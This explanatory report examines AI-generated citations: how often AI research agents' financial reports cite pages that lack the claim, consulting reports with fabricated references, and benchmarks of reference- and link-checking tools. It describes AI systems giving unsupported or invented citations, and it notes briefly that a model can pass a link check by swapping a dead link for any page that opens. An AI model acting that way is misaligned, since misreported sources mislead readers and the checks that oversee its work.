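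GPT-5 extracted the claims from each AI report along with their links, and another model compared each claim with the cited page. A claim was unsupported if the page didn't contain it. It was uncheckable if the link was too general, wouldn't open, or led to a page whose contents keep changing. These are the results for reports in Firm A's format:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
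| **OpenAI** | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| **Perplexity** | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| **Gemini** | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| **Grok** | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

An average OpenAI report had 23 claims, so about three of them lacked checkable support. Grok's had 19, of which about nine did.

In Firm B's format, OpenAI's support rate was 83.0%, Perplexity's 81.0%, Gemini's 45.0% and Grok's 40.6%. Gemini's rate fell by almost 25 points because its share of uncheckable claims rose to 43.3%, while its share of unsupported claims fell to 11.7%. A low support rate can therefore mean that the cited pages don't contain the claims, as with Grok, or that the claims can't be checked, as with Gemini.

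Haque and colleagues describe three failures in detail, and in two of them the claim was true. One report correctly valued the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but cited a press release at an address that seems never to have existed. Another gave the right number of Amazon shares, but cited an article that doesn't mention that number. The third report wrongly said that a British investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024, while the government page it cited gives 3 November.

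Even when a cited source supports a claim, it can be a poor source. One report took its figure for Amazon's advertising growth from a post on X. Haque and colleagues sorted the cited websites into high-trust ones, such as company filings and Reuters, and low-trust ones, such as social media and some investing sites. In Firm A's format, 88% of OpenAI's web citations were high-trust, compared with 55% of Grok's.

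Grok nevertheless had the smallest average error of the four agents when forecasting companies' results in that format, 17.5% compared with 21.5% for OpenAI. The agents wrote their reports after the fact, sometimes after the companies had announced their results. Haque and colleagues told them to ignore later information, and they almost never cited any, but some of it may still have influenced the forecasts. Even so, these figures are no reason to assume that a well-cited report also forecasts well.

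### Why numbers did worse than descriptions

About four-fifths or more of the claims in these reports were numeric, such as a profit margin, a date or a share price. The rest were descriptive, such as a statement that a company faces a lawsuit. In Firm A's format, every agent supported its descriptive claims more often:

| | Numeric claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 84.9% | 89.4% |
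| **Perplexity** | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| **Gemini** | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| **Grok** | 50.2% | 61.9% |

The same was true in Firm B's format, except for Perplexity, whose numbers did slightly better. Perplexity's reports in that format contained only about three descriptive claims each, so the exception may be due to chance.

Haque and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a numeric claim can be wrong in more ways than a descriptive one. "Revenue grew 12% in 2025" is correct only if the company, measure, period and value are all right. If an agent gets each right 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole claim will be right only 85% of the time (0.96⁴). A descriptive claim can be loosely worded and still be supported. For example, a page that discusses a lawsuit in any detail will probably support the statement that the lawsuit exists.

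Some numbers also change after the report is written, so a link to live share prices will show a different price by the time someone checks it. That probably explains some of the uncheckable claims, but not most of the unsupported ones. For Grok and Perplexity, the largest group of unsupported numbers came from financial statements, which companies publish in documents that don't change. For OpenAI, the largest group was ratings of companies' environmental and social records, at 31%. That is probably only ten errors, since all of OpenAI's percentages match a total of 32.

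Errors in the checking may also account for part of the gap. If a page gives revenue for two years and the report states the growth rate, the judge has to calculate the rate before it can pass the claim. The study did not measure how often its judge rejected correct numbers for this reason.

Models also have trouble finding and calculating figures even when they have the data. *From Comprehension to Reasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models access to a database on Chinese listed companies. The average score was 79.8 out of 100 for checking a statement against the database, 57.6 for calculating a figure from it, and 50.9 for applying rules that took several steps. These averages include some small models that often failed to answer in the required format. GPT-5 scored higher on all three, at 88.3, 72.8 and 68.5. On the hardest tasks, it scored 77.8 for choosing the right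 kind of figure and 64.7 for choosing the right record. A model that chooses the wrong record can report a genuine revenue figure for the wrong company or date.

### How the professional reports compare

Haque and colleagues also tried to check the professionals' reports, which often contain no citations. They used GPT-5.2 to extract the claims and search the web for evidence on each one. For Firm A, it confirmed 75.9% of the claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors. The figures for Firm B are unusable because the three percentages in the paper add up to only about 56%.

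Firm A's 75.9% and Perplexity's 75.6% measure different things. An AI claim passed only if its cited page supported it, while a professional's claim passed if any page on the web did. An analyst may also rely on a private database or a conversation with the company's managers, which a web search can't find.

The 4.7% figure is probably an overestimate. When Haque and colleagues checked some of the supposed errors, most came from rounding or from sources that disagreed. One report said that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion. The press release implied $6.5 billion, and the model had marked any difference above 1% as an error. Another report gave the pharmacy chain CVS an operating income of $14.6 billion for 2023, about 6% more than the $13.7 billion the company had announced. That gap is too large to be due to rounding, though analysts sometimes adjust a company's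 figures.

So the AI reports gave readers more to check than the professional ones did. A client who reads an uncited report from Firm A trusts the firm's analysts and reputation. An AI report has links instead, which help only if the reader opens them.

### From one misread number to a wrong recommendation

The following example is invented. Marrowby Pumps had revenue of £200 million in 2023 and £224 million in 2025, and its annual report says that revenue has grown 12% since 2023. An AI system reads this as 12% a year. The correct annual rate is 5.8%, because 1.058 × 1.058 is about 1.12.

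An analyst uses the growth rate to estimate what the company is worth. The analyst projects revenue five years ahead, assumes that 10% of it will be profit, and values the company in 2030 at 12 times that profit. Because money in 2030 is worth less than money today, the analyst then discounts the result by 9% a year:

value today = revenue × (1 + growth)⁵ × 0.10 × 12 ÷ 1.09⁵

This leaves out any cash the company pays its owners before 2030, but it is enough to show how the error grows:

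| | Misread growth (12% a year) | Correct growth (5.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue in 2025** | £224m | £224m |
| **Revenue in 2030** | £395m | £297m |
| **Profit in 2030** | £39.5m | £29.7m |
| **Value in 2030** | £474m | £357m |
| **Value today** | £308m | £232m |
| **Compared with a market price of £260m** | 18% higher | 11% lower |

Haque and colleagues treated a valuation at least 10% above the market price as a recommendation to buy and one at least 10% below it as a recommendation to sell. By that rule, the misreading turns a "sell" into a "buy".

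The citation for the growth rate would look sound to a hurried reader, because the link opens the right annual report and a search for "12%" finds the number. The analyst calculated the £308 million, so it has no citation. Someone who checked all of the arithmetic and every source except the annual report would find nothing wrong.

A careful reader could also catch the error by comparing the growth rate with the company's revenue in earlier years. Showing how the valuation changes under different growth rates would help too. The professional analysts in the JPMorganChase study routinely described good and bad scenarios, while the AI reports usually gave a single estimate.

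Some AI reports also contradicted themselves. One listed revenue growth of 8% a year as an assumption, but the revenue in its forecast table grew by almost 10% a year. A citation check can't find that mistake, because neither figure comes from a source.

### Deloitte, KPMG and PwC

The best-known business cases come from consulting firms. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm repaid part of its fee for a government report that contained false AI-generated citations, according to AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. The report, written for the employment department, reviewed the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte acknowledged the errors and supplied a corrected version, as it later did in Canada.

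The Australian government had a contract, so it could ask for money back. Readers of the other reports mostly could not, because the firms gave those reports away to attract clients.

KPMG's report *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, covered how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero found that only five of its 45 citations were accurate. In the breakdown quoted by Going Concern, 28 of the others pointed to a real source but had a reworded title or some made-up details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes 40 of the 45 titles as fake, which makes it sound as though those works didn't exist, when most of them did.

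The claims in the text were a bigger problem, because correcting the references would not have fixed them. The bank UBS, the Swiss state railway, London's transport authority and Britain's National Health Service all told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed how they use AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG removed the report and began an investigation. It said it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include having people "validate content and verify independent sources". That statement neither confirms nor denies that AI wrote the false passages, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* lists the case as an allegation.

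GPTZero then examined four reports that PwC's Middle East firm had published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations in them met its definition of a fabricated reference, including a paper on air quality in Riyadh that the named journal never published. Unsupported citations were the more serious problem:

| What the report claimed | What the cited source contains |
|---|---|
| **Danish public institutions use data from "Citizen Pulse", a PwC system for collecting public feedback** | Denmark's public services website, which doesn't mention Citizen Pulse |
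| **Two US government agencies use Citizen Pulse** | A software company's press release that mentions neither the agencies nor Citizen Pulse |
| **China has 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles** | A figure of 3.58 million for 2024 |
| **A statistic about 60% of electric vehicle owners in the US** | A survey of research on cyberattacks and a newspaper article, neither of which contains the statistic |
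| **A 73% figure from PwC's own survey of chief executives** | An article about AI agents that doesn't mention the survey |

The charging figure is more than three times too high. GPTZero suggests that it is actually the number of electric cars sold.

GPTZero found no public evidence that any of the governments named in the report uses Citizen Pulse as PwC describes it. It concedes that PwC's Australian firm ran surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023, so the report may have exaggerated something real.

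PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it "is updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin. That would be enough for the Riyadh paper if another study supports the same point. It isn't enough for the charging points, where the number has to change, or for the Danish claim, which PwC would have to withdraw unless it can show that Denmark uses the system. (Researchers at PwC's separate US firm wrote *Cited but Not Verified*, which measured how often AI makes this kind of mistake.)

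GPTZero sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and its article on PwC ends by inviting readers to try the product. But anyone can check whether a cited page contains the claim. The Financial Times verified the PwC findings, and the organisations in KPMG's report disputed the claims about themselves.

The evidence that AI wrote the text is weaker. GPTZero's own detector puts the chance that AI wrote the whole Citizen Pulse report at 84%, but critics often fault such detectors for flagging human writing, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article on another GPTZero investigation. GPTZero says its separate tool for checking references is more than 99% accurate. One link in the PwC reports also contains a ChatGPT tag, but like the tags in the US children's health report, it shows only that someone used ChatGPT to find a source. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly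 published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* questions whether the errors are an AI problem at all. People also exaggerate in marketing papers, and GPTZero attributes some of the mistakes to human carelessness.

These cases can't show how common the problem is, because GPTZero found the reports with an automated search for suspicious citations and has not said what share of consulting reports pass. The search found reports from EY, KPMG and PwC, so the problem isn't confined to one firm. Cawley (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, that a paper from Accenture, another large consultancy, was accused of containing up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

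### What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Financial regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, set out its position in an annual report released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, explains that the rules are the same whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonable system for supervising its business. If a firm uses AI in that system, its procedures may need to address the model's accuracy and reliability.

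FINRA also suggests that firms test their AI tools for accuracy, keep records of prompts, answers and model versions, and have people regularly check the output for errors. It presents these as steps to consider, not new duties, and none specifically involves comparing a claim with its source. Yet the most common use FINRA found among its members was summarising documents and extracting information from them, and a misread number can easily enter an analysis this way.

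Older rules on investment research come closer to requiring a support check. FINRA's Rule 2241 requires firms to have procedures designed to ensure that the facts in a research report come from reliable information and that any price target has a reasonable basis. The CFA Institute, which runs a leading qualification for analysts, requires its members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for their recommendations, backed by research. An analyst who copied Marrowby's growth rate from an AI summary without opening the annual report would have trouble meeting either standard.

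The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, also requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views. This helps establish who is responsible, but an analyst can sincerely hold a view based on a false number. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, must judge whether their evidence is relevant and reliable, so they still need to examine a contract even when they have an AI summary of it.

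These rules don't cover most of the consulting papers. A report that promotes a firm's services to governments is not investment research, even if the firm also audits companies. The firms' own policies apply, but KPMG's guidelines already called for human checks.

### Would anyone notice a loss?

None of the studies and reports described here identifies an investor who lost money because of a false AI citation. Zhu and colleagues warn that errors in financial reports can cause severe losses, but give no example. The Deloitte refund is a documented cost, though Deloitte paid it for its own mistake.

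The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such losses don't happen, partly because outsiders rarely see the reports. According to Haque and colleagues, most equity research from investment banks is visible only to the banks' customers. GPTZero could search for faulty consulting papers because the firms had put them online, but it can't search a bank's private research or an investment fund's internal memos. A client who finds an error may also settle the matter privately. The Next Web asks how carefully KPMG checks its contract work if it published a public report with such faults, but only the firm and its clients could answer that.

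Ordinary forecasting errors also make a false number hard to detect. Firm A's revenue forecasts in the JPMorganChase study were off by an average of 10.6%. In the Marrowby example, the misread growth rate would make the first-year forecast about 6% too high (£251 million instead of £237 million). An investor who saw the company miss that forecast would have no special reason to suspect the citation.

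The final valuation would be 33% too high, but that might not stand out. Six months after publication, Firm A's estimates of what shares were worth differed from the market price by an average of 30%. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the report. To trace a loss to the misread growth rate, the investor would have to find the 12% among the report's inputs and read the sentence in Marrowby's accounts that it came from. Few people do that after a bad investment. Even for those who do, the AI summary the analyst worked from may no longer exist, which is one reason to keep the records that FINRA suggests.

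## Can software tell whether a cited source exists?

Looking up references is repetitive, so checking whether a source exists is the easiest part of citation verification to automate. Current checkers can catch most fabricated references, but they also flag real ones. Where fabrications are rare, most warnings are false alarms, and a person has to sort through them.

### How a checker works

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps:

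1. Convert the document to plain text and find the reference list. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, take the text after the last "references" or "bibliography" and cut it wherever a new bracketed number begins.
2. Split each reference into fields: title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and any identifier.
3. Resolve the identifier, if there is one, to see which work it belongs to.
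4. Search several databases for the title and authors.
5. Score how closely the best match agrees with each field.
6. Return a verdict: verified if the fields agree, corrupted if a real work matches but some details are wrong, and not found if nothing comes close.

The scoring step involves the most judgment. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that rates the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

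score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The software labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. The year doesn't affect the score. If the software can't find the authors or journal in the reference, it uses the title's rating for that field.

Neralla and colleagues tried this on 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. One of the six had a title that perfectly matched a real paper's, shared a third of its authors with that paper, and had no journal that the software could read. It scored 60 points for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the journal, a total of 83.3.

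The listed authors were a much better clue than the title, because many fabricated titles closely resembled real ones but the authors rarely matched. Yet this formula gives 60 points for a title that matches perfectly, so the checker can never call a reference with such a title likely hallucinated, even if every author is wrong. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the authors more weight. Their test included no sound references, so it can't show how often the checker flags them by mistake.

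### Why "not found" does not mean fabricated

No database lists everything, and some take weeks or months to add a new paper. An author may have translated a foreign title into English, or cited an early version of a paper that later changed its name. Rao and Callison-Burch tried to fetch records for 1,131 versions of real papers through a lookup service. The service returned nothing for 122 (10.8%) and a record with the wrong title for another 54. The lookup worked less than half the time for medical papers, partly because of paywalls.

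A checker therefore needs a rule for what to do when databases disagree. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared three rules, using the same references and the same three databases each time:

| Flag a reference if... | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **any database lacks it** | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| **fewer than half of the databases have it** | 41.7% | 20.1% |
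| **all three lack it** | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule wrongly flags almost three-quarters of the sound references. The most lenient one rarely flags a sound reference but misses most corrupted ones, because their titles still match a real work. Kim and colleagues get better results by also flagging a reference when a database has the work but its record contradicts the details given.

Lookups can also fail for technical reasons. During the HALLMARK tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the team's requests. A checker that treats an error message as "no such paper" will report real papers as fabricated whenever a database is down.

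Finding a title doesn't prove that the work is genuine either. Bienz and colleagues traced one non-existent conference paper to ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a manuscript. On the day the citing paper was due, someone had posted a text there with the same title, bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and empty figures. Google Scholar entries for papers that don't exist can mislead a checker in the same way.

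### How accurate are the checkers?

HALLMARK is a set of 2,526 references for testing checkers. Kim and colleagues made most of the bad ones by altering real references, and they sorted the errors into 14 types by how much work a person would need to detect them:

| Effort | Types of error |
|---|---|
| **Easy** | Invented DOI; non-existent venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; a year in the future |
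| **Medium** | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; wrong authors; a preprint cited as a published paper; a real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing authors |
| **Hard** | A title that is one or two words off; a realistic reference that is entirely invented; a preprint with the wrong venue and year |

They tested 12 language models that judged each reference from memory, without looking anything up, as well as several checkers that search. These are some of the results on the main test set:

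| | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **DOI lookup only** | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| **GPT-5.1 with database searches** | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| **bibtex-updater** | 82.0% | 5.1% |
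| **bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but also flagged more sound ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, which is the strictest rule in the earlier comparison.

The last two rows have the best scores, and both use bibtex-updater, a conventional program without a language model. Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its scores as an upper bound. The combination in the last row sends a reference to Claude only when bibtex-updater can't decide, which happened about a fifth of the time. On a second set of references, bibtex-updater alone wrongly flagged 8.0% of the sound ones, and the combination wrongly flagged 5.8%.

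Models that check references from memory are especially unreliable on new papers. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged about 60% to 89% of the sound references from 2024 and 2025, apparently because they tend to flag papers that are unfamiliar. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 only 12.0%, possibly because their training data included more of those papers.

A published error rate is only a rough guide to what a user will get. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Even with identical instructions and settings, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, presumably because something in the underlying service had changed.

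*HALLMARK* counts a real paper cited with the wrong venue as a hallucination, which not everyone would do. If flags on real works with wrong details count as false accusations instead, bibtex-updater alone outranks the combination. The benchmark's mix of errors is also artificial because it has roughly equal numbers of each type, whereas 40 of the 72 bad references the team classified from published audits were realistic references to works that didn't exist.

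### From generated errors to real ones

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether results on artificial errors also hold for real manuscripts. One of their test sets has 3,586 sound references and 2,500 bad ones that they generated. The other has 2,889 sound references and 467 bad ones from real papers and other scholarly records. They scored each checker with F1, which combines the share of bad references caught with the share of flags that are right. A perfect checker would score 1.

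| | Bad references caught (generated → real) | Sound references wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CiteAudit's own checker** | 100% → 100% | 4.7% → 3.5% | 0.968 → 0.903 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 75.2% → 75.2% | 14.2% → 14.3% | 0.769 → 0.571 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 91.4% → 78.4% | 0% → 47.8% | 0.955 → 0.331 |
| **GPTZero** | 72.4% → 72.4% | 17.8% → 47.0% | 0.734 → 0.312 |

GPT-5.2 went from raising no false alarms to wrongly flagging almost half of the valid references. Real reference lists contain abbreviations, small typos and odd formatting, which a checker has to tolerate while still catching fabricated references. When Shi and colleagues replaced the language model in their checker with exact text matching, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 86% to 23%.

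Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was a quarter lower on the real set than on the generated one, even though its error rates hardly changed. CiteAudit's own checker wrongly flagged a smaller share of sound references in the real set, yet its F1 fell too. Both scores fell because bad references made up only 14% of the real set, compared with 41% of the generated set, so false alarms were a larger share of the flags.

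Shi and colleagues argue that their generated errors closely resemble real ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of both. That comparison leaves out the sound references, where GPTZero's error rate more than doubled. Their own checker caught every error, but that result needs independent confirmation because the same team built the checker and labelled the references. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the checker's flags are right in the real set, 82% in one place and 86% in another.

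### Why most flags can be false alarms

The share of flags that are right depends on how common fabrications are:

share of flags that are right = (*c* × *f*) ÷ (*c* × *f* + *w* × (1 − *f*))

Here *f* is the share of references that are fabricated, *c* is the share of fabrications that the checker catches, and *w* is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags.

If a checker caught 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, only about 7% of its flags on arXiv papers would be right, because few of the references are fabricated. Yin and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were hallucinated in August 2025. Out of 10,000 such references, the checker would catch 37 of the 39 fabricated ones, but it would also flag 498 of the 9,961 sound ones.

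In the neurocritical care study, 28.3% of the references chatbots produced without searching were fabricated. At that rate, the checker would catch 2,689 of the 2,830 fabrications in a set of 10,000 references and wrongly flag 359 sound ones, so about 88% of its flags would be right.

The same calculation with measured rates gives these results:

| | Flags that are right if 0.39% are fabricated | Flags that are right if 28.3% are fabricated |
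|---|---|---|
| **CiteAudit's own checker** (real references) | 10% | 92% |
| **bibtex-updater** (HALLMARK) | 6% | 86% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 from memory** (HALLMARK) | 2% | 70% |
| **GPTZero** (CiteAudit, real references) | 0.6% | 38% |

These figures are approximate because both benchmarks tested the checkers on corrupted references as well as fabricated ones. Someone who wants to find both kinds would count more of the flags as useful.

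If a checker catches 95% of fabrications, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.37% of sound references, or one in 270, for at least half of its flags to be right at the arXiv rate. The lowest rate of wrong flags for any checker on the real references in *CiteAudit* was 3.5%, about nine times that. Overall accuracy, such as the 99% that GPTZero advertises, can hide this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.6% accurate on the arXiv papers.

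A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running the flagged references through another checker with the same 95% and 5% rates would raise the share of correct flags from 7% to 59%, provided the two checkers' errors were unrelated. Two programs that search the same databases will often miss the same obscure paper, so a person who can look elsewhere is a better second check.

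Kim and colleagues base their advice on this arithmetic. A conference that screens thousands of papers with few reviewers should choose a checker with a low false positive rate, even if it misses some fabrications. An author checking a draft can use a more aggressive checker, because fabrications are likely to be more common there and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. An aggressive checker also makes sense when a missed fabrication would do serious damage, or when people will review every flag anyway. For papers from the past year, Kim and colleagues found no reliable tool unless the instructions reminded the model that its training had a cut-off date. Even then, some models mostly responded by declining to judge. The researchers recommend that users investigate every flagged citation before concluding that it is fabricated.

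### Checking links while the model writes

Checking a web link is simpler than checking a reference, because software can try to open the link. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study of ten search-enabled models and deep research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from 2024 or 2025. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links these systems gave didn't open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% seemed to be invented.

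The study's checker, urlhealth, requests each page and sorts the links into four groups. A link is live if the page opens. If the site reports that the page doesn't exist, urlhealth searches the Wayback Machine to tell dead links from likely hallucinated ones. It labels a link unknown if anything else happens, such as a timeout or the site blocking software.

About 10% of the links from OpenAI's Deep Research didn't open, but the archive had copies of roughly two-thirds of those, so the agent had probably found real pages that had since disappeared. For four of OpenAI's smaller search products, the archive had no copy of any failed link, which suggests the models made up the addresses, though each sample had fewer than 40 failed links.

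Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can also make the rates too high. They report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search products. The gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three-quarters of all the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than the average search product.

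The team then gave urlhealth to three models and let them correct their own links while answering 435 questions:

| | Links that failed before | Links that failed after | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The unknown links make these results look slightly better than they are. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of them in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for each model, another 1% to 2% of all its links don't work. The results are still a large improvement, and they came from a program of 83 lines.

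However, the checker helps only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that urlhealth had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed. The test also didn't measure whether the replacement links supported the claims, and a model can pass this kind of check by swapping a dead link for any page that opens.

References also improve when the model can compare them with a publisher's record. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three search-enabled models to cite 931 papers, and 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. That rose to 78.3% after the models revised them against official records. Revising in a separate step introduced new errors 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and looked up records in a single step.

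### Screening papers at AI conferences

AI conferences began using these checkers on a large scale after fabricated references turned up in papers they had accepted. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported on 4,841 papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations by hand. These appeared in 53 papers according to Kim and colleagues, or 51 according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

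If the papers averaged 40 references each, about 0.05% of the references were confirmed fabrications. At that rate, only about 1% of the flags would be right from the checker that catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones.

The ICLR conference used software to compare every reference in its 2026 submissions with several databases and a web search before deciding which papers to accept (ICLR, 2026). The organisers say the software had a "significant false positive rate", but they don't publish the rate. They give the example of a real paper cited under an English translation of its title. If each of the 19,525 submissions had 40 references and the false positive rate was 5%, people would have had about 39,000 false alarms to clear.

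ICLR had people check every flagged reference. The senior reviewers responsible for each paper looked first, and then the programme chairs checked all the flagged references, so at least three people saw each affected paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. It rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules of any kind but doesn't say how many had invented references.

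Other conferences have responded differently. The NeurIPS board said it was "actively monitoring developments", according to the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). Downes (2026) reports that the Association for Computational Linguistics removed around 100 papers from its 2026 conference and told their authors to use the normal resubmission process. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had found more than 100 affected papers among those accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, another language technology conference.

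EMNLP now has some of the toughest penalties and may reject a paper for a single "unverifiable" reference and bar all its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in every 2026 submission, with senior committee members verifying the flags. *CiteAudit* reports a high false positive rate for GPTZero. That figure comes from a team with a rival checker, but even a much lower rate would leave the committee with many sound references to clear. "Unverifiable" is also broader than "fabricated" and could cover a real report that no database lists, so an author accused on that basis needs a chance to produce the document.

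## Can software tell whether a source supports the claim?

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate than checking whether the source exists, because two careful people can read the same source and disagree. In favourable tests, software now agrees with people on about nine claims in ten, but a checker can reach that figure and still miss most of the bad citations.

### How a support check works

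A support check usually has five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citation.
3. Fetch the source.
4. Find the passages that bear on the claim.
5. Compare them with the claim and return a verdict (supported, contradicted or not found) with a quotation.

Splitting can strip a claim of its context. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected test items from 14 sets of claims and documents, then removed about 42% of them because the statement was ambiguous or could not be verified on its own. One removed statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to.

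Pairing claims with citations depends on how much text each citation is assumed to cover. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the test on clinical guidelines, GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer. Only 49.6% of its claims had a citation when each citation counted for just the nearest claim, compared with 86.3% when a citation could count for up to five. Hirsch and colleagues instead had a model look for each claim's citation in the same sentence, then in the same paragraph or section, and then in earlier sections.

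Paywalls stop many checks at the third step. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for scientific papers that works around this. When it can't open a cited paper, it collects open-access papers that cite the same work and extracts what each one attributes to it. A language model groups these statements by subject. Each group scores +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and groups with more influential papers count for more. The checker accepts the citation if the weighted total is above 0.3 and rejects it if the total is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if the total is in between or if there are fewer than six papers.

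This method tests what other authors say about a paper, which may differ from what the paper contains. If dozens of authors have copied the same misquotation, the vote will confirm it. Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

When BibAgent can open the source, it ranks the paragraphs by how close they are in meaning to the claim, keeps the top ten, and narrows those to three. A small classifier then reads them three sentences at a time. If its confidence that a passage supports or contradicts the claim is above 90%, the check ends. Otherwise a large model reads the three paragraphs and answers five times, and the checker reports "undecidable" unless at least three answers agree. This process used 45% to 79% less text than giving the model the whole paper. But if the right paragraph isn't among the first ten, later steps can't recover it.

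Simple search methods often miss relevant passages. *Verifiable by Construction* measured how often a search found the guideline section that a question came from. Matching by words found it among the top five results 72.5% of the time, and matching by meaning 79.7%. A language model that read short summaries of the sections found it 91.9% of the time while returning about four sections. The risk-of-bias study described earlier relied on matching by words.

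A checker can also have the right document and still compare the claim with it incorrectly. *ScientistCrew* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers in which most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searches for the number will find it and miss the error. The same mistake is easy to make with tables, because a figure means little without its row and column headings.

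"Contradicted" and "not found" are also hard to tell apart. In *LLMpedia* (2026), experts reviewed 99 verdicts from an LLM judge, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". The experts' own totals were 37, 24 and 38, and they disagreed with the judge most often about "refuted".

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the verdicts for a whole text. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, define them as follows:

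citation recall = claims that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim ÷ all citations

Here is an invented report on Marrowby Pumps with four claims and six citations:

| Claim | What the cited sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue grew 12% in 2025** | Annual report: the 12% figure | Yes | 1 of 1 |
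| **Hospitals are the main customers, and the factory is at full capacity** | Annual report: the hospitals. Trade magazine: the factory | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| **The company has 900 staff and will hire 200 more** | Careers page: the 900 staff only | No | 1 of 1 |
| **The company has no debt** | Annual report: a £30 million loan. Product catalogue: nothing relevant | No | 0 of 2 |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and citation precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. For the same report, a method that tests each source separately against the whole sentence would pass only the first of the six citations, or 17%.

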